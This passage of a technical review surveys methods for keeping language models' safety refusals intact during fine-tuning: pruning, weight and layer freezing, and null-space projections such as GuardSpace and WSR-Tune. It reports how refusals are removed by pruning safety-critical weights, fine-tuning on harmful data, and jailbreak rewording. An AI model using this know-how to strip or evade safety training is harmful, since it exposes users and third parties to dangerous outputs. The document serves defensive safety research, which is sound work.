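This inference is sound, but it supports few conclusions about any single weight. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above 1, both inputs equal 1 on harmful requests, and the weights are w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.01. Deleting w₁ ends the refusals and deleting w₂ changes nothing, so a score based on deletion ranks w₁ far above w₂. If a developer freezes w₁ and fine-tuning lowers w₂ to −2.5, the sum falls to 0.5 and the model stops refusing. Changing w₂ by a given amount always had the same effect as changing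 w₁ by that amount, so w₂ didn't become important during training. The score didn't reflect this because it measured only the effect of deleting each weight.

Such an experiment therefore shows that the unprotected weights could jointly change the behavior. Determining whether training made them relevant or they already were requires measuring the same weights before and after training.

### Scoring weights by size, movement and regrowth

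Magnitude pruning, the most common method, scores each weight by its absolute value. Engineers train a network, delete its smallest weights, retrain the others and repeat. *Movement Pruning* (Sanh, Wolf and Rush, 2020) points out that this score is poorly suited to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the smallest ones are mostly those that were smallest before, so the new task barely affects which weights engineers delete.

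Sanh and colleagues instead score each weight W by how fine-tuning moves it:

S = −Σ (∂L/∂W) W

The sum runs over the training steps. Each term is positive if gradient descent pushes the weight away from zero and negative if it pushes the weight toward zero. Under plain gradient descent, the total is proportional to the change in W², as long as the weight stays active. A weight that grows from 0.05 to 0.08 gets a positive score, and one that shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4 gets a negative score. Movement pruning would keep the first weight and delete the second, although the second is still five times as large. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a review of pruning methods, contrasts movement pruning with an earlier method that used only the gradient's absolute value.

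The difference was largest when few weights remained. With 3% of BERT's weights left, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on a question-answering test was 54.5 after magnitude pruning and 76.3 after movement pruning, compared with 88.1 for the full model. With more than 70% of the weights left, magnitude pruning did better. A weight's size was therefore a poor guide to the few weights that mattered most for a new task, although it was a good guide to which weights could be removed. Some small pretrained weights clearly mattered after fine-tuning, but Sanh and colleagues didn't measure what those weights did before fine-tuning.

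Other methods let deleted weights return. Dynamic sparse training regularly removes the lowest-scoring active weights and activates an equal number of inactive ones, chosen at random or by the size of their gradients. In *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 240-million-weight language model this way, with a quarter of the weights active at a time. The loss jumped after each swap. Removing weights without activating others caused no jump, so the low-scoring weights were safe to delete.

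The problem came from the regrown weights' first steps. Adam scales each step by the weight's past gradients, and a regrown weight has none. With the usual settings, its first step is about 0.1/√0.001, or 3.16, times the learning rate, however small its gradient is. When Xiao, Wu and colleagues kept the optimizer's history for these weights, the jumps shrank or disappeared. A weight that contributes nothing while it is inactive can therefore do damage as soon as training moves it. However, the models were trained from scratch, and most of the regrown weights were not the ones that had just scored low.

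*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen et al., 2026) compares several ways to recover pretrained models from extreme pruning. SEFT lets fine-tuning update pruned weights, then prunes again to restore the intended size. The paper's own method, ETAPS, removes weights permanently in 32 stages, training the model and recomputing the pruning scores between stages. The table shows the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B on Wikipedia text, which was 5.5 before pruning. Wanda and SparseGPT prune in a single step.

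| Method | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, no retraining | 6,477 | 9,558 | 124,000 |
| Wanda, then full fine-tuning | 31.3 | 69.5 | 195.8 |
| Wanda, then SEFT | 38.7 | 79.5 | 160.3 |
| SparseGPT, then SEFT | 30.7 | 50.8 | 92.5 |
| ETAPS | 21.0 | 28.6 | 46.1 |

The two SEFT rows start from different choices of which weights to remove, and the gap between them persists even though SEFT can restore removed weights. ETAPS did best without restoring any. This suggests that keeping the scores up to date matters more than restoring removed weights, although ETAPS also has the advantage of starting from the full model.

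### Concepts that return after pruning

Perplexity can show that a model has recovered from pruning, but not which parts took over the work of the pruned ones. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tracked individual neurons, the units that make up a layer. They fine-tuned three small language models (DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2) to label the names of people, places and organizations in text. They ranked the neurons in each model by how differently each neuron responded to location names and to other words. A neuron's saliency is its position in this ranking, scaled so that the top 100 neurons score 1. They pruned the more salient half of the neurons and retrained the model on the labeling task.

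DistilBERT's F1 score across all types of name fell from 0.94 to 0.03, then recovered to 0.92 after two passes through the training data. This shows how quickly a model can relearn a concept from labeled examples. The retraining data contained labeled location names, so the result doesn't show whether a concept would return during unrelated training.

After retraining, the salient neurons were distributed differently across layers. The last layer's share of them fell from 22% to 9% in DistilBERT, while the share of layer 4, two layers earlier, rose from 14% to 20%. They also shifted toward earlier layers in DistilGPT2 and spread out fairly evenly in GPT-2. Some of this shift would happen even if the remaining neurons responded to location names no more strongly than before, because saliency is a rank and the pruned neurons were concentrated in the later layers, so removing them moves other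 neurons up.

Records of single neurons are better evidence. One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT originally responded most strongly to words such as "Thoroughbred", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After retraining, its top words were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic". Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were primed to take over because they already represented something similar, though they warn that the relationship is loose. If they are right, a neuron that ranked low for location names could still have had something to do with places.

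In Lo and colleagues' control experiment on DistilGPT2, pruning a random half of the neurons lowered F1 from 0.44 to 0.22, while pruning the most salient half lowered it only from 0.43 to 0.39. This suggests that saliency was a poor guide to which neurons that model needed, although Lo and colleagues take the smaller drop as confirmation that they had removed important features. Saliency measures how a neuron responds to a word, which may differ from how much the rest of the network uses that response.

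Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, use the same kind of recovery as a defense. They look for safety neurons by comparing a model's responses to closely matched harmful and harmless prompts, and freeze the neurons that differ most. They then gradually prune these neurons, starting with the highest-scoring ones, while training the model to prefer refusals. By the end, all the original safety neurons are switched off, so any remaining refusals must depend on other parts of the model. Finally, they restore the pruned neurons.

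To test the result, they searched the new model for safety neurons and pruned those. They graded the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 and kept the worst grade for each request over five rounds of pruning. Across four models, the average was between 0.71 and 0.81 without the defense and between 0.11 and 0.33 with it. Tripling the number of pruning rounds raised the average with the defense to at most 0.39.

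For Gemma-2-2B, they also checked whether the preference training alone was responsible:

| Neurons pruned during training | Harmfulness after the pruning attack |
|---|---|
| No training or pruning | 0.71 |
| Training, none pruned | 0.52 |
| Training, random neurons pruned | 0.50 |
| Training, safety neurons pruned | 0.23 |

Switching off those neurons clearly made a difference, but it is less clear which parts of the model refusals now depend on. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko reran their search on the new model instead of pruning the original neurons again, so pruning may have become less effective partly because the search got worse at finding the right neurons. That can't be the whole explanation, because removing a single refusal direction from the activations also became much less effective in all four models. They did not study fine-tuning attacks, so their results don't show whether refusals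 that depend on more of the model would also survive further training better.

### Freezing the weights that refusals depend on

Pruning important weights forces a model to use others. Freezing them should do the opposite and preserve what the model already does. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, tried both on Llama2-7B-chat. They scored each weight by

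average of |W · ∂L/∂W|

which estimates how much the loss on an example would change if the weight were zero. They computed the score once for refusals of harmful requests and once for ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions.

Deleting less than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 for the original model. When Wei and colleagues deleted the top-ranked weights for refusals without the comparison with ordinary instructions, accuracy fell to about 0.35, because many of those weights were also needed for general language ability.

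They then froze the top-ranked weights for refusals and fine-tuned the rest of the model on harmless Alpaca instructions. The table gives the attack success rate afterwards:

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

The matrices inside Llama2-7B's layers hold 96.1% of its weights, and every percentage in the first column is a multiple of a tenth of that figure, so the percentages appear to be shares of the whole model, not of the critical 3%. If so, freezing nearly half the model's weights, chosen for their importance to refusals, made no difference once there were 50 training examples. Even the modest protection with 10 examples may come from having fewer weights to train, since the comparison doesn't include freezing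 a random set of the same size.

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. This is possible, but they didn't trace any pathways, and there is a simpler explanation in how they score weights. The score multiplies the gradient by the weight's current value, so a weight near zero scores low even if refusals are very sensitive to changes in it. Freezing the highest-scoring weights therefore leaves weights like w₂ in the opening example free to change. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) likewise notes that freezing identified safety neurons doesn't generally stop later fine-tuning attacks.

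Another of their experiments suggests that some low-scoring weights affected safety from the start. Deleting the weights with the lowest scores for refusals made the model slightly more resistant to attempts to elicit harmful answers by changing how it samples words. Each deletion should have had almost no effect, but many small effects can add up. Since this happened without further training, it supports the view that the scores were incomplete to begin with.

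### Freezing the layers where refusals recover

If scoring individual weights misses some of the important ones, a developer could freeze entire layers instead. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this defense on six models in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They first fine-tuned each model on harmful examples until it stopped refusing. Then they looked for the depth at which they could restore refusals by replacing one layer's output with the original model's at every word of the prompt and answer. This was more thorough than the replacement by Guo and colleagues, which covered only the position where the answer begins.

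In Llama-3.1-8B, substituting the original model's activations at about layer 15 or later restored at least half of the refusals. The later layers had also changed, but they still produced refusals when given these activations. This could mean that the important damage was in the lower layers and that freezing them would prevent it.

Lee and colleagues froze every layer up to the recovery depth and repeated the fine-tuning with 100 harmful examples. They counted explicit refusals and had a separate safety model judge whether the answers were unsafe. The ranges cover three training runs:

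| Model | Layers frozen | Refusals before | Refusals after, layers frozen | Unsafe after, nothing frozen | Unsafe after, layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% |
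| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% |

Explicit refusals almost disappeared in every model, but the defense still reduced the number of unsafe answers. Safe answers that weren't refusals rose from 7% to 30% of the total, and two thirds of them contained a legal or ethical warning. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network gave almost none of this benefit, so the choice of layers mattered.

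The defense worked better against small amounts of harmful data. Llama still refused after training on ten harmful examples, but not after 25. With mixed datasets, it refused 74 to 92% of harmful requests when 5% of the data was harmful, but only 8 to 14% when 15% was. Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing can protect a model when a customer's data accidentally includes a few harmful examples, but not when an attacker chooses the data.

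Lee and colleagues also repeated the search for the recovery depth. When they froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama, the depth moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. It had to move above the frozen layers, because these were identical to the original ones and replacing their outputs could change nothing, but it moved about ten layers further than necessary. In the five other models, it was two to nine layers above the frozen part. When they froze only layers 0 to 5 of Llama, the depth stayed at 15.

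The upper layers' changes couldn't end refusals by themselves in the unrestricted run, but they did when only those layers could be trained. The recovery test identifies which layers' changes ended refusals in one training run, but it is a poor guide to which layers could end them in another. The upper layers also mattered before fine-tuning, since removing the refusal direction from the final layer alone eliminated refusals in the original models that Lee and colleagues examined. The freezing experiments concern whole layers, so they don't show that any direction with low curvature became sharp.

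### When changes can reach frozen weights

A frozen weight's effect can still change during fine-tuning, because training other weights can change the input it receives. In *What Should We Freeze?*, Aguilar (2026) tested how much this matters by training an image classifier, originally trained on 100 kinds of object, to recognize digits. In some runs, Aguilar cut every connection from the trainable neurons into the frozen ones. Apart from the one-time effect of the cut, the frozen neurons' outputs could then no longer change.

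Aguilar froze 70% of the classifier's neurons, chosen by how much they contributed to the layer's output, and cut their incoming connections. The classifier kept 57% accuracy on the old images, compared with 33% on old images from the same classes after fine-tuning the whole network at a low learning rate. Choosing neurons by their contribution helped only when their incoming connections were cut. Without the cuts, it preserved less accuracy than choosing them at random.

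Ordinary language models don't allow this isolation, because every layer reads from and adds to a shared running state. For them, Aguilar proposes a score called drift-value, which estimates how much an update to a weight would disturb the model's later computation:

drift-value = r² × average of x²

Here x is the input that the weight multiplies, and r estimates how strongly the layer's output at that position carries forward. The formula resembles the K-FAC curvature λμ, except that r² replaces a measure of how much the loss depends on the output. The weight's own value doesn't appear in the formula. In the opening example, w₁ and w₂ would get the same score if their outputs carried forward equally.

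To compare scores, Aguilar taught Qwen3-1.7B 150 invented facts. Except in full fine-tuning, all the attention weights were frozen, and most runs also froze the top 35% of each feed-forward matrix according to some score. Old-task accuracy is the lowest result on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 25%:

| Frozen weights | Old-task accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 57.7% |
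| None | 26.3% |
| Attention only | 35.6% |
| Attention and a random 35% | 42.6% |
| Attention and the top 35% by Wanda | 45.8% |
| Attention and the top 35% by drift-value | 50.2% |
| Attention and the top 35% by empirical Fisher | 51.1% |

All these models learned about 99% of the new facts. Wanda multiplies a weight's size by the size of its inputs, so it estimates the effect of deleting the weight. The scores that estimate the effect of changing a weight did better, as the example with w₁ and w₂ would suggest. Even with the best score, accuracy fell by more than six points. That loss must have started with changes to the lower-scoring feed-forward weights or the few other parameters left trainable.

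Aguilar found no clear difference between drift-value and empirical Fisher after 40 epochs on any of six models. After 160 epochs, drift-value preserved 4.3 points more accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the two scores still did not clearly differ in three other settings. Both were computed from the starting weights, so the gap could mean that the Fisher scores had gone out of date. When Aguilar recomputed the Fisher scores every 20 epochs, the two no longer clearly differed.

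The rankings changed during training. After 40 epochs, a newly computed Fisher selection contained about two thirds of the weights in the previous one, while a new drift-value selection contained about 86%. Random selections of this size would share about 35%. Some of the change in the Fisher selection is probably noise, because two sets of calibration prompts gave selections that agreed on only about 82% of the weights before any training. Changes in the model's errors can also shift the empirical Fisher. Still, the overlap after training was well below 82%, which is some of the most direct evidence that fine-tuning changes which weights score as important.

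## Whether safety can be protected by steering updates elsewhere

Freezing selected weights or layers often fails to protect refusals because the remaining weights can still change how the model responds to harmful requests. Null-space projection is instead meant to keep each layer's outputs on harmful requests unchanged. In published tests, these defenses have kept refusals largely intact, even when the training data included some harmful examples. Their protection depends on which prompts the developer used to find the directions and on how well the constraint holds during training.

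### How GuardSpace works

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, propose GuardSpace, a form of LoRA that controls both where training starts and where it can go. For each weight matrix W, the method has five steps:

1. Run 520 harmful prompts through the aligned model and collect the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix X. Compute C = XXᵀ.
2. Apply singular value decomposition to WC. A component of this product is large if harmful prompts produce strong inputs that W also passes on strongly.
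3. Multiply the components by C⁻¹, which turns their sum back into W. Use the 128 components with the smallest singular values as the starting value B₀A₀ of LoRA's trainable product.
4. Compute C again from another 520 harmful prompts, and build a projection P onto the eigenvectors whose eigenvalue is zero.
5. Train A and B in the formula W − B₀A₀P + BAP.

BA equals B₀A₀ at the start of training, so the model is initially unchanged. After training, the update is (BA − B₀A₀)P. Since PX = 0 for the inputs X from step 4, the layer's outputs on those inputs stay the same however A and B change.

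Including C in step 2 changes which components look unimportant. In the earlier example, W = diag(10, 0.1) and the layer's inputs have mean squares of 0.01 and 100, so WC = diag(0.1, 10). GuardSpace would therefore train the component with weight 10, while MiLoRA would train the one with weight 0.1. The weight of 10 is the better choice here because it has the lower curvature.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples at a time, 10% of them harmful. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to unseen harmful prompts that a moderation model flagged as unsafe. Each cell gives the harmful score, then the accuracy on the new task:

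| Model and task | Before training | LoRA | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, film reviews | 2.4 / 28.9 | 48.0 / 94.5 | 1.2 / 95.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, news topics | 2.4 / 64.7 | 17.6 / 84.3 | 2.4 / 85.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, math | 2.4 / 13.8 | 56.0 / 23.8 | 3.6 / 28.0 |
| Qwen-2-7B, math | 4.8 / 49.0 | 30.0 / 66.4 | 3.2 / 65.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, math | 2.0 / 77.2 | 50.0 / 69.8 | 2.8 / 70.2 |

GuardSpace kept the harmful score close to its original level, and models usually learned the task at least as well as with LoRA. Gemma's math accuracy still fell by seven points with either method. When the harmful share of Llama's math data varied from zero to 20%, the harmful score stayed between 1.2% and 3.6% with GuardSpace. With LoRA, it was 8.8% when none of the data was harmful and 60% when 20% was.

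An ablation on the same math task tested the two safeguards separately. Starting in the low-scoring components without the projection gave a harmful score of 52.0%, barely better than LoRA's 56.0%, while using the projection without that starting point gave 5.2%. Starting in low-scoring components therefore did little to protect safety, because nothing kept training in those directions. The protection came from the projection, which constrained every training step.

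### What a fixed null space guarantees

If the projection is exact and covers every trained matrix, it stays valid for the prompts that define it, however far the weights move. The sharpening of flat directions during training doesn't affect this guarantee, because it doesn't depend on an estimate of curvature.

However, an exact null space disappears after relatively few examples. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, added harmful examples one at a time and checked when the activations after a model's last layer spanned every direction. Depending on the model and dataset, this took 13 to 91 examples, or roughly 5,000 to 12,000 tokens. GuardSpace uses 520 prompts, so some of the eigenvalues it treats as zero may be very small but nonzero, in which case a large enough update can still change the outputs.

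The guarantee also covers only part of a conversation, because GuardSpace collects inputs from harmful prompts but not from the refusals that follow them. An exact projection would preserve the model's choice of first word, but it may not cover the inputs that later words of the refusal produce, so a model could in principle begin to refuse and then comply.

Protection on new requests depends on how closely their inputs resemble those in X. Zhang and colleagues found a harmful score of 24.8% with 120 prompts, but it leveled off at 4% to 6% with more than about 220. Projections based on each of three prompt collections, or on a mixture of them, worked well. A few hundred prompts seem to be enough to protect against similar requests.

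GuardSpace requires whoever runs the training to apply its projection. It can therefore protect models that a company fine-tunes on its customers' data, but not models whose weights anyone can download and train.

### Constraining weights and activations together

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that restricting the weights is not enough. If training changes a layer's weights by ΔW and its input by Δh, the layer's output before its activation function changes by approximately

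WΔh + ΔWh

A projection can make the second term vanish, but the first remains, so a changed input can still lead to a harmful answer.

The argument is correct for one layer, but it leaves out where Δh comes from. An exact projection on every trained matrix would make Δh zero throughout the network for the chosen prompts. The first term matters if the projection is approximate or if some matrices are trained without one. Peng and colleagues' projection is approximate because it keeps every direction with an eigenvalue below a small threshold, and they define it only for the down-projections.

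Their April 2026 method therefore adds a second constraint. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. About 70% of its training text comes from harmful prompts that the aligned model refuses. Before fine-tuning, they record the values of safety-related features on a set of harmful prompts. At every fine-tuning step, they run harmful prompts through the current model and penalize changes from the recorded values.

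The projection is fixed, while the penalty depends on what training has done so far. Neither gives a strict guarantee. The penalty only discourages change. The published algorithm projects the gradient, which keeps the weights within the permitted directions under plain gradient descent but not under Adam.

The table shows averages over film reviews, news topics and math. Each cell gives the harmful score, then the task accuracy. The comparison is with ordinary fine-tuning, not with the models before training:

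| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Coupled constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5 / 85.0 | 10.8 / 85.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0 / 87.2 | 9.8 / 87.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5 / 85.8 | 24.2 / 85.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2 / 90.7 | 10.1 / 91.6 |

The method prevented most of the damage with almost no loss of accuracy, though Mistral still gave unsafe answers to about a quarter of the harmful prompts. These scores can't be compared directly with GuardSpace's. Ordinary fine-tuning brought Llama-2-7B to 70.8% on math in these experiments and 23.8% in GuardSpace's, so the training must have differed considerably.

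Peng and colleagues also mixed harmful examples into the film reviews. When 5% of the examples were harmful, the harmful score was 10.5% with the defense and 72.7% without it. At 50%, the scores were 30.8% and 82.0%. In another test, the harmful score rose from 35% to 68% as they increased the learning rate. An approximate null space should fail this way, because its error grows with the size of the update.

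### Changing coordinates before freezing

*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* returns to freezing, but changes what a frozen number represents. Its method, WSR-Tune, from October 2026, runs harmful prompts and refusals through the model and computes the eigenvectors U of HHᵀ, where H contains the layer's inputs. It then rewrites the weight matrix as

W̃ = WU

An entry of W describes how strongly one output responds to a single input, while an entry of W̃ describes how strongly it responds to a whole pattern of inputs. WSR-Tune scores each entry of W̃ by the size of its gradient for the loss on refusals, freezes the highest-scoring entries (10% by default), and trains the rest. Because the score depends only on the gradient, an entry close to zero can score high, which was impossible with the score that Wei and colleagues used to freeze weights.

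The map stays fixed, and the constraint holds at every step because the frozen entries never change. Each cell below gives the average attack success rate over direct requests and three automated jailbreak methods, then the task accuracy. All the training data were harmless math problems, and the comparison is again with ordinary fine-tuning:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|
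| Llama-2-7B | 20.8 / 41.2 | 6.9 / 39.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 10.0 / 45.9 | 1.4 / 49.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.7 / 21.5 | 6.4 / 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.3 / 12.1 | 5.6 / 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.6 / 67.3 | 2.7 / 70.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4 / 69.8 | 5.0 / 70.8 |

The benefit was large for the two Llama-2 models and small for the others, which had less damage to prevent. For Llama-2-7B, the share of frozen entries made surprisingly little difference:

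| Entries frozen | Attack success rate | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.8% | 38.8% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 39.0% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 39.0% |
| 15% | 6.8% | 39.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 38.4% |
| 30% | 8.1% | 40.4% |
| 40% | 5.3% | 38.4% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 37.8% |

Freezing 1% worked as well as freezing 10%. One explanation is that a very small part of W̃ matters for refusals. Another is that the new coordinates change the training even with nothing frozen, because Adam's steps depend on the coordinates. A run in the new coordinates with no frozen entries would distinguish them.

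The smaller differences in the table are probably noise. In one check, the researchers reordered the rows of W̃ and flipped some of their signs, and the attack success rate was 8.4% instead of 6.9%. Apart from rounding, these changes should have had no effect, since the method would freeze the same entries and train the others in the same way.

Applying the same kind of freezing to the original weights of Llama-2-7B lowered the attack success rate from 20.8% to 9.2%, with a math accuracy of 40.4%. Using the new coordinates lowered it by only another 2.3 points, not much more than the noise. The new coordinates made a bigger difference in a separate safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, where the rate was 53.8% with nothing frozen. Freezing 10%, 30% and 50% of the original weights lowered it to 34.0%, 21.4% and 18.4%, while freezing 10% in the new coordinates lowered it to 14.7%.

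*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* also reports how selective the frozen directions were on examples not used to choose them. In the new coordinates, they accounted for 53% of the squared size of the layers' inputs on safety examples and 36% on math problems. In the original coordinates, the shares were 32% and 29%. The new coordinates separate safety from math better, but the frozen directions still contain much of the layers' input on math problems.

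### Why safety and ability share directions

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions that matter for safety and little else. For each of five Llama and Qwen models, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned version's and took the leading singular vectors of the difference, which some earlier defenses treat as the safety directions. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on math or on harmful answers.

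To compare two updates, they took the leading output directions that held a chosen share of each update's squared size. With these directions as the columns of Q₁ and Q₂, and k₁ and k₂ as their numbers, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap between two sets of directions is zero if the sets are at right angles and one if the smaller set lies entirely within the space spanned by the larger. Random sets of k₁ and k₂ directions in d dimensions have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d, which is 0.2 for sets of 100 and 200 directions in 1,000 dimensions.

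The harmful update overlapped most with the math update. If safety had its own directions, the harmful update should have overlapped most with the alignment update, because harmful training partly undoes alignment. The harmful and math updates both started from the same aligned model, which might have made them more alike. But when Ponkshe and colleagues replaced general alignment with training on safety alone, the safety and math updates overlapped most, and a shared starting point can't explain that as easily.

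To test what the leading alignment directions do, they also fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful answers, then kept only the part of the update that lay along a chosen set of directions. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, keeping the leading half of the alignment directions raised math accuracy from 47% to 55% and the average harmfulness grade, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 1.55 to 1.80. Keeping a random half raised both less, to 52% and 1.68.

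Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change to the weights along the alignment directions strongly affects behavior. This is plausible, because solving a math problem and refusing a dangerous request both require the model to work out what the user wants and choose a form of answer. Removing these directions from the mixed update therefore reduced both harm and math ability.

Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the comparison with activations, using 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of math problems and two of harmful text. The two harmful sets didn't always overlap more with each other than with the math set. But the overlap measure can't establish their claim that safety is linearly inseparable from other behavior. If harmful prompts have a value of +1 along some axis and harmless prompts have a value of −1, both groups occupy the same one-dimensional space, so their overlap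 is one, yet a threshold at zero separates them perfectly.

Their results also don't refute GuardSpace. They projected updates after training, when the model could no longer compensate for what was removed, whereas GuardSpace projects during training, so the optimizer can look for another way to learn the task. They also used differences between weights to restrict the outputs an update could write to, while GuardSpace restricts the inputs an update can respond to. The shared directions do suggest that such a defense would most hinder learning on tasks whose inputs resemble those of harmful prompts. For example, a projection might block much of what a medical assistant has to learn to discuss dangerous drug doses, while film reviews and school math are easier cases.

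### Whether a fixed map survives more training

Huang and colleagues use a null space to stop a model from learning from harmful examples at all. They collect the activations h that harmful examples produce after the model's last layer and build a projection N onto the directions those activations use least. For each later training example, they compute

r = ‖hN‖ / ‖h‖

A low r means the example resembles the harmful ones. If r is at or below a threshold, a gate zeroes the gradient passing back to the earlier layers. The defense assumes that people who download the model can train most of its weights but can't remove the gate.

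Fine-tuning on harmful data left the attack success rate unchanged in all six combinations of model and dataset. This result follows from the test's design, because the researchers set the threshold to block all their reference examples, which included the harmful training data.

In more informative experiments from August 2026, they continued training the last five layers of Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on harmless Alpaca instructions for four epochs. When the threshold was set to block 95% of the harmful reference examples, the gate let through at least 95% of harmless examples in five of the six combinations and more than 75% in the sixth. The training had moved the activations without mixing the harmful and harmless groups together.

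The description of this test is inconsistent, however. The text describes a fixed threshold, but the figure captions describe one that the researchers adjusted at every checkpoint. With adjustment, the test shows that the projection stayed useful, but not that an untouched gate would keep working. A smaller experiment on Qwen3-14B did keep the threshold frozen while the model trained on harmless data unlike the data used to set it:

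| Learning rate | Harmless examples let through | Harmful examples blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79% | 100% |
| 0.00001 | 78% | 100% |
| 0.00004 | 59% | 100% |
| 0.0003 | 100% | 0% |

The projection and threshold were the same in every row, but the layers before the gate had changed. Small updates left the gate working, moderate ones made it block more harmless examples, and large ones moved the harmful activations completely out of the blocked region. How long a fixed projection remains valid depends on how much training changes the model.

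In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) study guard models, which screen the inputs of other AI systems for harmful content. After fine-tuning on 2,000 Alpaca examples, the refusal rate of one guard model, Granite Guardian, fell from 85% to zero. Their defense, FW-SSR, finds 32 activation directions per layer that distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and penalizes movement along them. With this penalty, the refusal rate was 75%. The directions stay fixed, but every 50 steps the method updates how heavily it weights each one. They call these weights Fisher information, but each weight is the average squared activation along its direction, which is closer to input variance.

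The five defenses compare as follows:

| Defense | Fixed or refreshed | Constraint during training | Prompts that define it | Training tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardSpace | Fixed | Projection inside the weight formula | 520 harmful prompts | Up to 20% harmful data |
| Coupled constraints | Fixed projection, with activations checked at every step | Projected gradient and a penalty | Harmful prompts that the model refused | Up to 50% harmful data |
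| WSR-Tune | Fixed | Frozen entries | Harmful prompts with refusals | Harmless tasks, three epochs |
| Gradient Immunity | Fixed | Gate on each example | 100 harmful examples | Harmful data known in advance; harmless data, four epochs |
| FW-SSR | Fixed directions, refreshed weights | Penalty | 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts | Harmless data, three epochs |

These tests involve one round of fine-tuning, but developers often adapt a model several times. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* mentions a 2026 method for repeated adaptation, SafeAnchor, which combines Fisher-based gradient constraints with corrective training.

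Recomputing the null space between rounds of fine-tuning can preserve any damage from earlier rounds, because a null space computed from the current model protects that model's outputs. A developer can still recompute the directions, but should keep the original model's behavior as the target, as Peng and colleagues do with their recorded feature values.

### What to measure after fine-tuning

The most important check is to retest refusals with requests in several forms. After ordinary fine-tuning on math, the Llama-2-7B model in the WSR-Tune experiments still refused every direct harmful request. When an automated method reworded the requests persuasively, the attack success rate was 48.5%, which WSR-Tune lowered to 18.0%. Testing only direct requests would have shown neither the damage nor the benefit of the defense.

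Measurements of a model's internal geometry can't replace this test. In Hossain and colleagues' experiments, the refusal rate of another guard model, WildGuard, fell from 35% to 5% after harmless fine-tuning, while the separation between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts slightly increased. These percentages are rough because there were only 20 test prompts, but WildGuard still went from seven refusals to one.

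A defense should be tested on prompts that the developer didn't use to build it, and the original model should be tested on the same prompts. A defense can look successful next to an unprotected fine-tuned model even if it leaves the model much less safe than the original. Running the unused harmful prompts through the original and defended models and comparing each layer's outputs is also useful. If the outputs differ much more than they do on the prompts that define the projection, the projection doesn't cover the new requests well. If more training will follow, making small random changes to the weights, as in Bach and colleagues' experiments, can show how easily the remaining refusals would break.

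These tests are still needed when the planned training has low overlap with the safety directions. Overlap is the share of an update's squared length that lies along those directions, but the damage depends on how far the update moves the weights along them. Suppose the overlap is 0.1% and the curvature along those directions is 100. An update of length 1 then raises the safety loss by an estimated ½ × 100 × 0.001, or 0.05. An update of length 10 with the same overlap raises it by an estimated 5.

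A score taken before training also describes only the first steps, because later gradients can turn toward sensitive directions even if the first one avoids them. It is uncertain, too, which directions represent safety. In Ponkshe and colleagues' comparison, harmful training overlapped less with the alignment update than with the math update, so ranking datasets by their overlap with alignment could make a harmful dataset look safer than it is.
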